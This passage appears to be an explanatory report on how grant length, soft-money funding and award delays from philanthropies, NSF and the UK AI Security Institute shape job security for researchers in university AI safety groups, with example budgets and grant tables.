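# Grant length, soft money and job security in university AI safety research

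## What is soft money, and who in a university AI safety group depends on it?

Soft money is pay that comes from time-limited grants or gifts and stops when they end. Hard money is pay that a university guarantees from its own recurring budget. In most university research groups, the university pays the professor who leads the group, and outside funders pay nearly everyone else. Groups in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, are funded the same way. A researcher might spend years building tools that detect deception in language models while employed on a series of one- or two-year contracts.

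Universities distinguish hard money from soft money in their budget rules. The University of Louisville's *Soft Money* (1976, last revised June 2025) defines hard money as mainly state appropriations, tuition and fees, and certain endowment income. All other funding, including gifts, grants and contracts, is soft. The university must fund every tenured (permanent) and tenure-track (potentially permanent) professorship with hard money, except some that predate the rule. Other academic posts don't have this protection. If one loses its outside funding, the dean and a vice president review whether to keep it.

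### How the money reaches a group

A professor who wants to hire staff sends a funder a proposal, with a budget listing the people the project needs and how much of each person's time. If the funder agrees, it makes the award to the university, not the professor, as the University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP) states in its staffing policy, *Employment Under a Contract or Grant*. The professor becomes the principal investigator (PI), who directs the work and is responsible for it. The university employs the staff and pays their salaries from the award. Most funders also add a percentage for buildings and central administration, which universities call indirect costs.

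Grants differ from research contracts in what the funder can demand. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes a grant as an upfront payment for research whose results nobody can specify in advance. The funder cannot ask for the money back if the project fails. Under a research contract, the funder specifies what it wants delivered. The paper's example of a grant is a US National Science Foundation (NSF) award to the computer scientist Ronald Rivest for work titled "concrete computational complexity". Rivest and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, the first public-key encryption system, which NSF had not requested. Gifts come with even fewer conditions than grants. The donor supports a person or a field, asks for little reporting and often sets no end date, so a group can keep the money in reserve, which it usually cannot do with a grant.

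A university can charge salaries and other costs to a grant only between the grant's start and end dates. A renewal is a further award for the same line of work. The PI has to apply for it, and the funder has no obligation to people already on the payroll. A no-cost extension lets the university spend what is left of a grant after its end date, but it adds no money, so it does not help a group that has already spent its budget. If a PI takes six months to find a postdoc, for example, six months of salary will be unspent when the grant ends, and an extension lets the postdoc work those months. Under the US government's general grant rules, agencies can let a university extend a grant once, by up to twelve months, just by notifying them.

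### Who pays each person

A tenured **professor** has an open-ended contract on hard money, and funders have no say in whether it continues. In the United States, the hard-money salary usually covers the nine-month academic year. Many professors pay themselves from grants for part of the summer, so some of their income is soft. Before tenure, the department and the university decide whether to renew the contract, and they consider whether the candidate can raise money.

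A **research scientist** is a longer-serving researcher without a professorship, and is the most dependent on grants relative to experience. One such job at the University of California is "project scientist". *Article 22 Project Scientist Series* (2025), part of a union contract there, sets a first appointment of at least one year, provided that the university judges there is work and funding for it. The job ends automatically on its stated date. After a first performance review, a reappointment must last at least the normal interval between reviews, which is two or three years at most grades. A project scientist who works at least half time gains a right to sixty days' notice of non-renewal and written reasons for it only after eight consecutive years, and lack of funding remains an acceptable reason. If funding runs out mid-term, the university can use its layoff procedure.

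A **postdoc** has a doctorate and a temporary post, usually of one to three years. The University of California (2026) gives its postdoc employees a first appointment of at least two years, though it may release them at the first anniversary. It also caps total time as a postdoc, including time at other institutions, at five years, or six in unusual cases. A postdoc there can lose the job to the cap even if the grant continues. Some postdocs hold fellowships, which are also soft money, but for which the funder picks the person as well as the project. The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, as announced by the University at Albany, pays $80,000 a year and a further $10,000 for research costs, for up to three years.

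**PhD students** draw on several sources of funding over time. Research assistantships come from a professor's grant, teaching assistantships mostly from the department's hard money, and fellowships from whoever awards them. Research assistantships or traineeships were the main support for 58% of people who finished US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Many US departments promise several years of support to students who make good progress. When a grant runs out, these departments move students into teaching, so students can lose research time but keep their place in the program.

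**Engineers**, who build software and run experiments, are usually university staff on one-year or grant-length appointments. The PI decides whether the next budget has room for them. **Administrators** employed by the department are paid from hard money or indirect costs, while those who manage a single research centre often depend on that centre's grants. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Staudt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists technicians, staff scientists and lab managers among the people who depend on grants, along with postdocs, students and faculty on soft money.

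For everyone on a grant, renewal takes three decisions. The PI controls only whether the post stays in the budget. The funder also has to continue the funding, and the university has to issue the new contract.

### Why a job can rarely outlast its grant

A university that promised a job beyond the end of a grant would have to pay the salary from its own budget once the grant ended. Some can do this for a while, but Azoulay and Li note that most have little capacity to support researchers without outside grants. University rules therefore tie the end of the job to the end of the funding. At Wright State University in Ohio, a grant-funded post may not continue beyond its funding, and the university must state this in the advertisement, the contract and the salary notice. Under the UTEP policy, the funding can end when the grant expires, when the university or the funder terminates it early,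 or when the money runs out, whichever comes first. The university may then cut the person's hours or end the job if it finds no other money.

Some contracts let a university end a job before the stated end date if the grant has ended. The University of Illinois marks this condition with an asterisk after the salary on the appointment notice, according to its *Guidelines for Implementation of Soft Money Truncation Language* (2011). UNC-Chapel Hill's *Funding Contingencies for EHRA Non-Faculty Appointments Policy* permits a similar clause for non-faculty staff.

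A delay in hiring can shorten a grant-funded job, as happened with an AI safety post in London. In October 2025 a team leader announced a two-year postdoc in a mailing-list notice, *Post-doc in AI safety at King's College London* (2025). It was funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was renamed Coefficient Giving that November. King's College London (2025) offered a contract until 31 October 2027. In March 2026 King's College London (2026) readvertised the post for the same project with the same end date. A postdoc who started on 1 January 2026 would have had 22 months, and one who started on 1 May would have had 18. A no-cost extension might later restore the lost months, but a candidate deciding in March could not count on it.

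Other AI safety posts have been shorter. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems* advertised a job with funds for nine months or until 4 February 2026, whichever came earlier, "in the first instance". The money came from EPSRC, the UK's public funder of engineering research, through the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Also at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* offered twelve months' work on AI and biological risks. In the United States, *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)* describes a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI with two years of funding, renewable to three, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety* was for two years. These are a few advertisements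 rather than a survey, but none offers a job longer than three years.

### How many researchers hold such posts

Nobody publishes a count for AI safety alone, so the nearest figures are for computer science. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, surveys universities every year. Its *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* reports 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, the most the survey has recorded. Universities also reported a record 35,142 "nonfaculty researchers" with doctorates, a category that includes most research scientists. That was 18.5% more than in 2020.

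Computer science employs only a small share of postdocs and nonfaculty researchers. In 2024 it had 1,042 postdocs and 653 nonfaculty researchers, according to NCSES's *Postdoc and nonfaculty researcher employment, by field*, though the number of nonfaculty researchers had grown by 42.6% in four years. NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health* shows that research grants were the main support for 68.2% of the field's postdocs in 2023 and fellowships for another 8.3%, so at least three-quarters were on time-limited awards.

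The federal government is the largest single funder of computer science postdocs. According to NCSES's *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*, federal money was the main support for 39.4% of them in 2024, the university's own funds for 35.1%, and other domestic sources, which include foundations and companies, for 15.5%. AI safety groups probably rely more on those other domestic sources than the field as a whole, because philanthropies have funded so much AI safety work. Postdocs supported by university funds aren't necessarily on hard money, since a university can pay them from a one-off internal fund that is as temporary as any grant.

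*UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* (Sahin, 2026) found that 64% of research-only staff at UK universities were on fixed-term contracts (contracts with an end date) in 2024–25. Among staff who both teach and do research, a group that includes most professors, 94% had open-ended contracts. Research-only staff make up 21% of about 245,000 academics, so Sahin's figures imply that about 33,000 of them were on fixed-term contracts. Universities added 1,930 research-only posts that year, three-quarters of them fixed-term. David Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher-education site Wonkhe, puts the share of all academic staff on open-ended contracts at 71.45%, the highest in a decade. Research-only staff have benefited much less from this rise than teaching staff.

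UK law limits how long an employer can keep someone on successive fixed-term contracts. Under regulations from 2002, an employee who has had at least one renewal and four years of continuous service with the same employer becomes permanent, unless the employer can give an objective reason for another fixed term. A researcher who moves to a different university after each two-year grant never reaches four years. A researcher who does reach four years gets a contract without an end date, but the university can still make them redundant when the grant paying their salary runs out. It has to consult them first, look for another suitable post and give notice, and it owes redundancy pay to anyone with two years' service. Some universities issue open-ended contracts that state when the funding ends. The 64% figure therefore understates how many British researchers depend on grants, since some of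 the remaining 36% do too.

### An example group

An example US group has one professor, one research scientist, two postdocs and three PhD students, with a yearly payroll of about $900,000. Some of its salaries are based on published figures. Each student earns about $36,000, the median that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *STEM* (2026) for graduate researchers on federal grants at 48 large research universities. Each postdoc earns $80,000, the amount of the Buterin fellowship, which is a better guide to pay in AI safety than GAO's postdoc median of $62,200 at 45 universities. Using GAO's median would lower the payroll by about $46,000. The research scientist earns $120,000, close to GAO's median of $118,500 for all US workers with doctorates.

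The remaining figures are assumptions. The professor earns $20,000 a month, which the university pays for nine months and grants cover for two summer months. Benefits add 30% to every salary except the students', and each student costs a further $45,000 in tuition and health insurance. The table leaves out computing, travel and indirect costs, so the group has to raise more than the amount shown.

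| Post | Yearly cost | Money | If every grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, academic year | $234,000 | Hard | Continues |
| Professor, summer pay | $52,000 | Soft | Stops |
| Research scientist | $156,000 | Soft | Job ends |
| Two postdocs | $208,000 | Soft | Both jobs end |
| Three PhD students | $243,000 | Soft | Places survive if the department finds teaching work or other funds |
| Total | $893,000 | $234,000 hard, $659,000 soft | One secure post out of seven |

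Soft money funds close to three-quarters of the payroll, or about $55,000 a month averaged over the year. A group's runway is the number of months it can meet its payroll from money already in hand. At that rate, six months of runway for the soft-funded share would take about $330,000.

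## How long do grants for university AI safety research last?

Most grants for university AI safety research last between six months and four years, judging by those with public terms, and a few have lasted five. Since universities seldom promise a job beyond the end of the grant that funds it, grant length also limits how long most contracts in the field last.

### Philanthropic grants

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was an open competition to award about $40 million over five months. Grants for single projects would typically last from six months to two years, and could cover salaries as well as research expenses. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. New professors, and people looking for a professorship, could apply for a start-up package to set up a lab.

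Open Philanthropy also offered general support, which pays for an organisation's work as a whole instead of one project, but listed it for research organisations outside universities. An established professor would normally have had to propose a project with an end date, or ask only for research expenses such as computing. Anyone hired for a typical project would have had at most two years before the professor needed another grant.

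Grants from several smaller philanthropies cannot pay a salary for long. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mainly to individuals and new projects. A postdoc in the example group costs $104,000 a year with benefits, so the fund's largest grant would pay for one postdoc for a little under two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants in fixed rounds with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its median AI safety grant has been about $100,000, enough to pay for one postdoc for about a year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, divided $10 million among 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The average grant of $370,000 would pay for one postdoc for three and a half years if the group spent nothing on computing or indirect costs.

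The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funds the Buterin fellowship, with its three-year limit.

Some longer grants are small. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, gave Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for 2021–2025 to set up a lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. That is between $100,000 and $125,000 a year, depending on the start and end months, which is roughly enough to employ one postdoc. The foundation also gave £166,370 for 2021–2023 towards a new lab at Oxford. Grants like these can keep one person employed while a new professor looks for more money, but they can't support a group.

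### Berkeley's five-year grants

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley has had two five-year grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes the first, $5,555,550 to launch the centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In January 2021, seven months before the first grant's five years were up, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant that totalled $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024. The yearly average rose from $1.1 million to $2.4 million, enough to pay the soft-money salaries of the example group more than three times over.

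CHAI also received shorter grants during these years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes a two-year, $200,000 supplement for graduate students and postdocs. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donors.) A separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, received a two-year grant for CHAI's interns. Open Philanthropy raised that grant to $1,050,000 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

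The second five-year grant would have ended in January 2026 at the earliest. It may have ended later if Berkeley started spending it only when the first grant ended, or obtained a no-cost extension. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's public list of Berkeley grants included no later award to CHAI, although it included newer awards for other AI work at the university, such as $2,587,634 for computing. CHAI may have received a renewal since then, but neither the funder nor the centre appears to have announced a renewal or an end to the support.

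CHAI was still hiring in January 2026. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advertised a one-year job paying $124,200 to $156,000, with a possible extension depending on performance and funding. The person hired would set research directions, lead several projects and mentor PhD students, most of whom would need supervision for much longer than a year. The advertisement does not include the source of the salary, so the one-year term is weak evidence about what happened to the grant, but it shows that a centre with a history of five-year grants can still offer one-year jobs. CHAI's postdoctoral fellowship was also much shorter than either grant.

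### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

The US government has run one sizeable grant programme specifically for AI safety at universities. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for making systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars, safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed part of the money. NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, on about nine awards a year.

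Applicants could seek a "Foundation" award of up to $800,000 for up to three years, or a "Synergy" award of up to $1.5 million for up to four years. Synergy projects had to include experiments on a real system. The maximum Foundation award, spread over three years, is $267,000 a year, including indirect costs. That is about 40% of the example group's soft-money payroll, so a professor with one would still need other grants to support a group of that size.

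In the first round NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Six of them had to share their budget among groups at more than one university. The projects ranged from monitoring robots to a mathematical study of generative AI safety at Harvard.

NSF set two application deadlines for the programme, in May 2023 and January 2024, and has since archived it. A three- or four-year award was long by the standards of AI safety grants. Three-year awards from the first round would end around late 2026, and four-year awards about a year later. Their holders can't apply for another round, but they can apply to NSF's general computing programmes, where they compete with researchers from the rest of the field.

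### NSF's new five-year option

In August 2026 NSF released 12 funding notices worth over $1.5 billion in total for basic research across science and engineering. They include long awards for ambitious projects and short ones for testing ideas quickly. The following month, Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, explained in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that "exceptional researchers" will have more opportunities to request awards of five years or longer. He says long awards reduce paperwork and give researchers enough certainty to pursue questions that may not produce results at regular intervals.

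NSF is also expanding very short awards, which have applications of a few pages and fast decisions. Stone argues that researchers can often find out cheaply and quickly whether an exploratory idea is worth pursuing. The agency therefore intends to match each award's length to the research rather than lengthen all awards.

This could help AI safety groups with long-term research plans, but groups that request five years may not receive them. Stone gives no target for the number or share of long awards. The notices are also too recent for anyone to know how often reviewers will agree to the longer term, or whether they will expect a stronger record from applicants who request it than from those who request three years.

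### UK government grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded university researchers through several short-lived competitions. The largest, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The maximum award is £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants entered the first round and AISI chose 60 projects. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners had helped raise the fund to £27 million.

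AISI announced the awards in February 2026 and promised to open another round that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to apply in the summer would have had to find another funder or wait for the next scheme.

AISI's other main scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025. According to AISI's *Grants*, it offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. The university therefore pays the salaries first and claims the money back, so the grant adds little to a group's runway. An earlier AISI scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects and has closed.

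### How AI safety grants compare with others

The table lists the main awards and schemes. "Varies" means that the length depends on the project.

| Funder and award | Size | Length | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, launch of CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | August 2016 | Renewed in 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy, renewal for CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years | January 2021 | Due to end in 2026; no announced renewal |
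| Open Philanthropy, single projects in 2025 call | $50,000–$5 million | 0.5–2 years | 2025 | Closed |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon lab | $500,000 | 4–5 years | 2021–2025 | Ended |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, Oxford lab | £166,370 | 2–3 years | 2021–2023 | Ended |
| NSF, Foundation projects | Up to $800,000 | Up to 3 years | 2023–2024 | Archived |
| NSF, Synergy projects | $800,001–$1.5 million | Up to 4 years | 2023–2024 | Archived |
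| NSF, long awards in any field | Varies | 5 years or longer, on request | August 2026 | New |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Up to £1 million | Varies | July 2025 | Closed |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Varies | March 2025 | Open in mid-2025 |

These lengths are ordinary for American research. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, collected public records of grants to about 150 of the largest US research universities. The median grant was for $300,000 and lasted three years. Grants longer than six years were very rare. Fewer than 1.5% of all grants were that long and also smaller than $1 million, so hardly anyone had a small, long grant that could keep one or two key people employed between larger awards.

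Longer grants were usually larger. Each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding and about $40,000 more in annual funding. The records cover 2000 to 2012, because a more recent sample would have missed long grants that hadn't finished. They are a good guide to the grants US universities were used to when AI safety groups began to form, but not to whether grants have become longer or shorter since.

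Coefficient Giving has also chosen short terms for much larger grants to nonprofits. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems that may have harmful goals. That would come to at least $35 million a year, roughly fifteen times CHAI's annual funding under its second grant. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years.

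A two-year grant thus doesn't necessarily mean that the funder has doubts about the recipient. Its effect on staff can depend on the employer. A nonprofit may hire people on open-ended contracts and take responsibility for raising the next grant, while many universities set contracts to end when the current grant does.

### Why funders choose short terms

One reason long grants are scarce is that neither the funder nor the researcher knows in advance whether a project will succeed. Myers and Tham suggest that this scarcity may reflect staged investment, in which a funder pays for a first stage and looks at the results before deciding whether to pay for the next.

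Suppose a project costs $250,000 a year and needs five years, and the funder sees a 50% chance that it will look worth continuing after two. A five-year grant costs $1.25 million. If the funder pays for two years and then decides, it spends $500,000 for certain and has a 50% chance of spending another $750,000. Its expected cost is $875,000, which leaves an average of $375,000 for other projects. But the staff then have a 50% chance of losing their funding after two years. The calculation assumes that two years are enough to tell a good project from a bad one. If they aren't, the funder may stop projects that would have succeeded.

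Funders also expect their priorities to change. The 2025 call covered 21 research areas, from detecting hidden reasoning to removing dangerous knowledge from models, and Open Philanthropy warned that its ranking of them would probably change. It described the competition as partly an experiment to measure demand for AI safety funding. A five-year commitment to one area would have made it harder to act on the results. Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive can also push funders to spend soon. Coefficient Giving now argues that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and growth take time.

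Yearly budgets make long grants awkward even for a funder with stable priorities. For example, a fund might receive $10 million a year, pay every grant in full at the start (up-front funding), and support groups that each need $250,000 a year. With two-year grants, it can make 20 awards a year and support 40 groups at a time from the second year. With five-year grants, it can make only eight awards a year, so it takes five years to reach 40 groups and rejects many more applicants in the meantime.

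Grant length also affects how quickly the fund can change direction. Each year it reconsiders half of its groups under two-year grants and a fifth under five-year grants. Longer grants are safer for staff. If the donor stops giving, a group that has just received a five-year grant has five years of money, while a group on a two-year grant has two at most. Some funders promise several years and pay in yearly instalments, which allows more awards at the start but makes later payments depend on later budgets.

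Government funders face similar constraints. NSF made its AI safety awards subject to the availability of funds in each fiscal year. The US National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, limits a single grant period to five years, as Myers and Tham note.

Professors put only modest pressure on funders to offer longer terms. When Myers and Tham surveyed 4,175 US professors about hypothetical grants, the average respondent would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year to spend the money. Respondents valued a percentage increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as the same percentage increase in its length. However, the survey did not include postdocs, research scientists or students. Tenured professors may reasonably prefer a larger budget because their own salaries are mostly hard money. A research scientist would probably value the extra year more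 than they do.

### A five-year PhD on shorter grants

The mismatch is clearest for PhD students, who need support for longer than most grants last. At the example group's $81,000 a year, a five-year PhD costs $405,000, which is more than the median US grant.

A professor who supports a PhD student only from two-year grants needs three of them to cover the whole degree. The first must be in place before the student starts, and the professor then has to win two renewals or replacements. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so more than a third of these students would lose their grant funding before finishing.

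The 80% success rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the chance of covering all five years at two success rates, for a student who starts on the first day of a grant.

| Length of each grant | Awards needed | Renewals needed | All five years covered, at 80% per renewal | At 90% per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 4 | 41% | 66% |
| 2 years | 3 | 2 | 64% | 81% |
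| 3 or 4 years | 2 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 years | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Lengthening grants from three years to four makes no difference here, because either length requires one renewal. It does help students who join partway through a grant. A student who joins with one year left on a three-year grant needs two more awards, and with an 80% chance of winning each, the chance of winning both is 64%. A four-year grant would leave the same student two years, and they would need only one more award.

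A real Berkeley grant had the same gap. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the university $1,111,000 over three years so that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt could fund students, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. At the example group's costs, that would support four students with money left over. A student who started a five-year PhD when the grant began would have needed two more years of support after it ended.

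Teaching work can support many students during a gap between grants. Professors can also reduce the risk by admitting fewer students than their current grants could pay for and, if the funder allows it, saving the difference for later years. In the example group, having two students instead of three would save $81,000 a year. After two years, the savings would pay for one of the remaining students for two more years.

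## How fast does the money arrive from philanthropies and from federal agencies?

In 2025, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety aimed to decide on proposals in about two months, and it has since approved at least one grant in under two weeks. NSF takes about six months on average, and one university reports that its successful NSF proposals now take more than a year. Universities rarely issue grant-funded contracts before they have the grant, so a professor with a pending proposal can only ask a good candidate to wait.

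### A philanthropic proposal, step by step

A professor who applied to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and to invite strong applicants to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget. These documents and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with applicants for larger ones. The funder aimed to decide roughly two months after the application. It expected that requests for research expenses alone, such as computing, could go faster, but those grants don't pay anyone's salary.

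After Open Philanthropy approved a grant, it had to complete legal checks and pay the university, and the university had to accept the money, before the professor could start hiring. A university's research office reads the terms, negotiates any it can't agree to, and opens an account to which the group can charge salaries. This takes long enough that Florida State University tracks its average processing time for awards, including time spent waiting for the department to make revisions. A dispute over indirect costs or publication rights can use up much of the time saved by a fast funder.

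### Coefficient Giving's growth and its limits

Open Philanthropy sped up its grantmaking after it became Coefficient Giving. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, according to Coefficient Giving. Staff have also shortened investigations and removed steps that delayed grants they were clearly going to make. In one case, they approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. The funder can move this fast for someone it is eager to support, but an ordinary professor who wants to hire two postdocs should expect a longer wait. The 12 days also don't include the time between approval and payment.

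The funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building also rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

University groups may not receive a proportional share of this growth. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and small grants take more staff time per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker needs 20 hours to investigate a $500,000 university grant and 100 hours to investigate a $20 million grant to a nonprofit. Forty of the university grants would total the same $20 million but take 800 hours. The funder has moved towards large grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey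 Irving.

The two-week and two-month targets applied only to the 2025 call, which closed on 15 April 2025. A professor who missed it has to find another open programme or interest a grantmaker directly. Coefficient Giving's staff are putting more effort into finding founders for new organisations, which takes more of their time than answering applications. The same staff also handle renewals, so a group whose work the funder likes can still wait for someone to investigate its renewal while its current grant runs down.

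### An NSF proposal, step by step

NSF no longer takes applications to its AI safety programme, so a professor would now apply to a general call such as NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Future Computing Research*. The first delay is the time spent preparing the proposal. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days for this after it announces an opportunity, and many need them because a full proposal can take weeks of work.

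When the proposal arrives, NSF staff check that it follows the rules on content and format, and they may return it without review if it does not. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, then chooses outside experts to review it individually, as a panel, or both. NSF used to require at least three reviewers. The minimum is now two, and one of them may be an NSF employee, according to a summary of the rules by UCSF (the University of California, San Francisco). The University of Utah describes changes to review in December 2025 as a way to help NSF make its awards for the 2026 fiscal year faster. (The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.)

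The programme officer reads the reviews and considers how the project would fit with others that NSF funds. The officer then recommends an award or a rejection, and a more senior manager makes the final scientific decision. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.

Even a positive answer is only a recommendation. It goes to a separate office, where grants officers check the budget and the university's eligibility, usually within 30 days. Only these officers can commit money, and NSF warns applicants not to treat anything a programme officer tells them as a commitment. In *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, an article for the Association of American Universities (AAU), Agarwal reports that NSF told a researcher it would fund two pending proposals in spring 2025, but the grants never came. The researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc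 and a full-time research staff member.

NSF has a faster route for some smaller projects. Its staff review RAPID proposals, for urgent research, and EAGER proposals, for untested early-stage ideas, without outside experts. UCSF lists new maximums of $300,000 for RAPID and $400,000 for EAGER, each $100,000 higher than before. A maximum EAGER grant could pay for one postdoc in the example group for two years, with money left for indirect costs. It suits a professor who wants to test a new method for detecting deception in language models, but not one who needs to renew a whole group's salaries.

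### How long NSF takes in practice

NSF's average time from submission to decision was close to its six-month goal in each of the last five years for which it has published figures. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives averages of 5.83 months for fiscal 2021, 5.60 for 2023 and 6.49 for 2025, and a target of 6.00 for 2026 and 2027. NSF's leaders also want 75% of applicants to have a decision within six months (Cobb 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute took about seven months from launching its Alignment Project to announcing awards.

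The NSF average includes rejected proposals and only counts the time until the applicant learns the decision, so a successful PI can wait longer for usable money than the average suggests. An official at one AAU member university told the association that the university's successful proposals now take an average of 395 days, and that those still under review have been waiting an average of 207 days.

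The averages come from one university, which Agarwal does not name, and she does not say how many proposals they cover. A few very late awards could raise the average a lot, so the 395 days are better read as a wait that a PI should be able to survive than as the wait most PIs should expect.

The delay can also depend on the university. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) cites internal NSF records showing that the office that finalises grants took an average of ten days. But it had held 33 proposals from Duke, Harvard, Princeton, Yale and their collaborators for an average of 91 days. In April 2026 the office had marked future awards to the four universities as on hold. It removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale on 28 May and released a few grants. None of the affected researchers the reporters contacted had known about the block. Harvard hosts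 a project in NSF's AI safety programme, so these delays could affect researchers in the field.

### Why NSF made so few new awards in 2026

NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026). *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 awards in fiscal 2026 by 17 September, two weeks before the year ended. It had made 8,600 by the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, the nonprofit that compiled the figures, said NSF had in effect finished making grants for the year. If so, the 2026 total is the lowest in at least 40 years.

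By 5 July 2026, computer science had lost a smaller share of its NSF awards than most fields. NSF's computing directorate had made 474 awards, 43% below its average of 838 at that point in fiscal 2021–2024. Awards across the whole agency were down 63% on the same comparison, according to Agarwal's figures. Computing still had 364 fewer awards than average, each of which might have paid for students or postdocs.

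The federal government shut down for 43 days from October 2025, and the White House then delayed the release of NSF's budget, Garisto reports. NSF also had fewer people to process proposals. In February 2026 its staff was 65% of its size a year earlier, mostly because of voluntary resignations, according to Cobb.

These delays were not the only problem. NSF sped up over the summer, making about 4,000 awards between 5 July and 17 September, but by then it had committed only $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. Congress had cut the budget by much less, 3% according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026).

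NSF has moved some of the money for ordinary grants elsewhere. Joel Widder, who writes about US science policy, compares the agency's spending plans in *IMHO* (Widder, 2026). Congress gave NSF's research account the same amount in fiscal 2026 as in 2024, about $7.18 billion, but the six directorates that fund traditional research, including computing, together lost $860 million. A newer directorate that promotes technology and partnerships with business gained $283 million, and most of the rest went to programmes that cut across fields, to administration and to polar research. Widder also cites reporting by *Science* that NSF cut hundreds of core programmes by 20–30% or more, months after Congress had approved the budget. One internal memo told programme officers to withdraw recommendations that were already waiting for final approval and not to "communicate anything to PIs."

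NSF's explanation is partly different. Its spokesperson told Physics Today that the shutdown had affected the timing of awards, and that longer and larger awards reduce paperwork for researchers. Larger awards mean fewer awards from the same budget, but they can't explain why NSF had committed $1.8 billion less than it had a year earlier.

NSF has two years to use each year's budget, so it can spend what remains of its fiscal 2026 money until September 2027. Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Physics Today that NSF has traditionally committed the money in the first year. A PI whose proposal has received good reviews but no award therefore can't tell whether the money is late or has gone to something else.

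### How up-front funding reduces the number of new grants

Paying a grant in full up front protects its staff from later budget cuts. But an agency that switches from yearly instalments to up-front funding will make fewer new grants for a few years, even if its budget stays the same.

Suppose a hypothetical agency has $90 million a year, and each of its grants pays $200,000 a year for three years. If it pays in instalments, it supports 450 groups at a time. Each year 150 grants end and 150 new ones start. The 300 grants in their second and third years cost $60 million, and the first instalments of the new ones cost the other $30 million.

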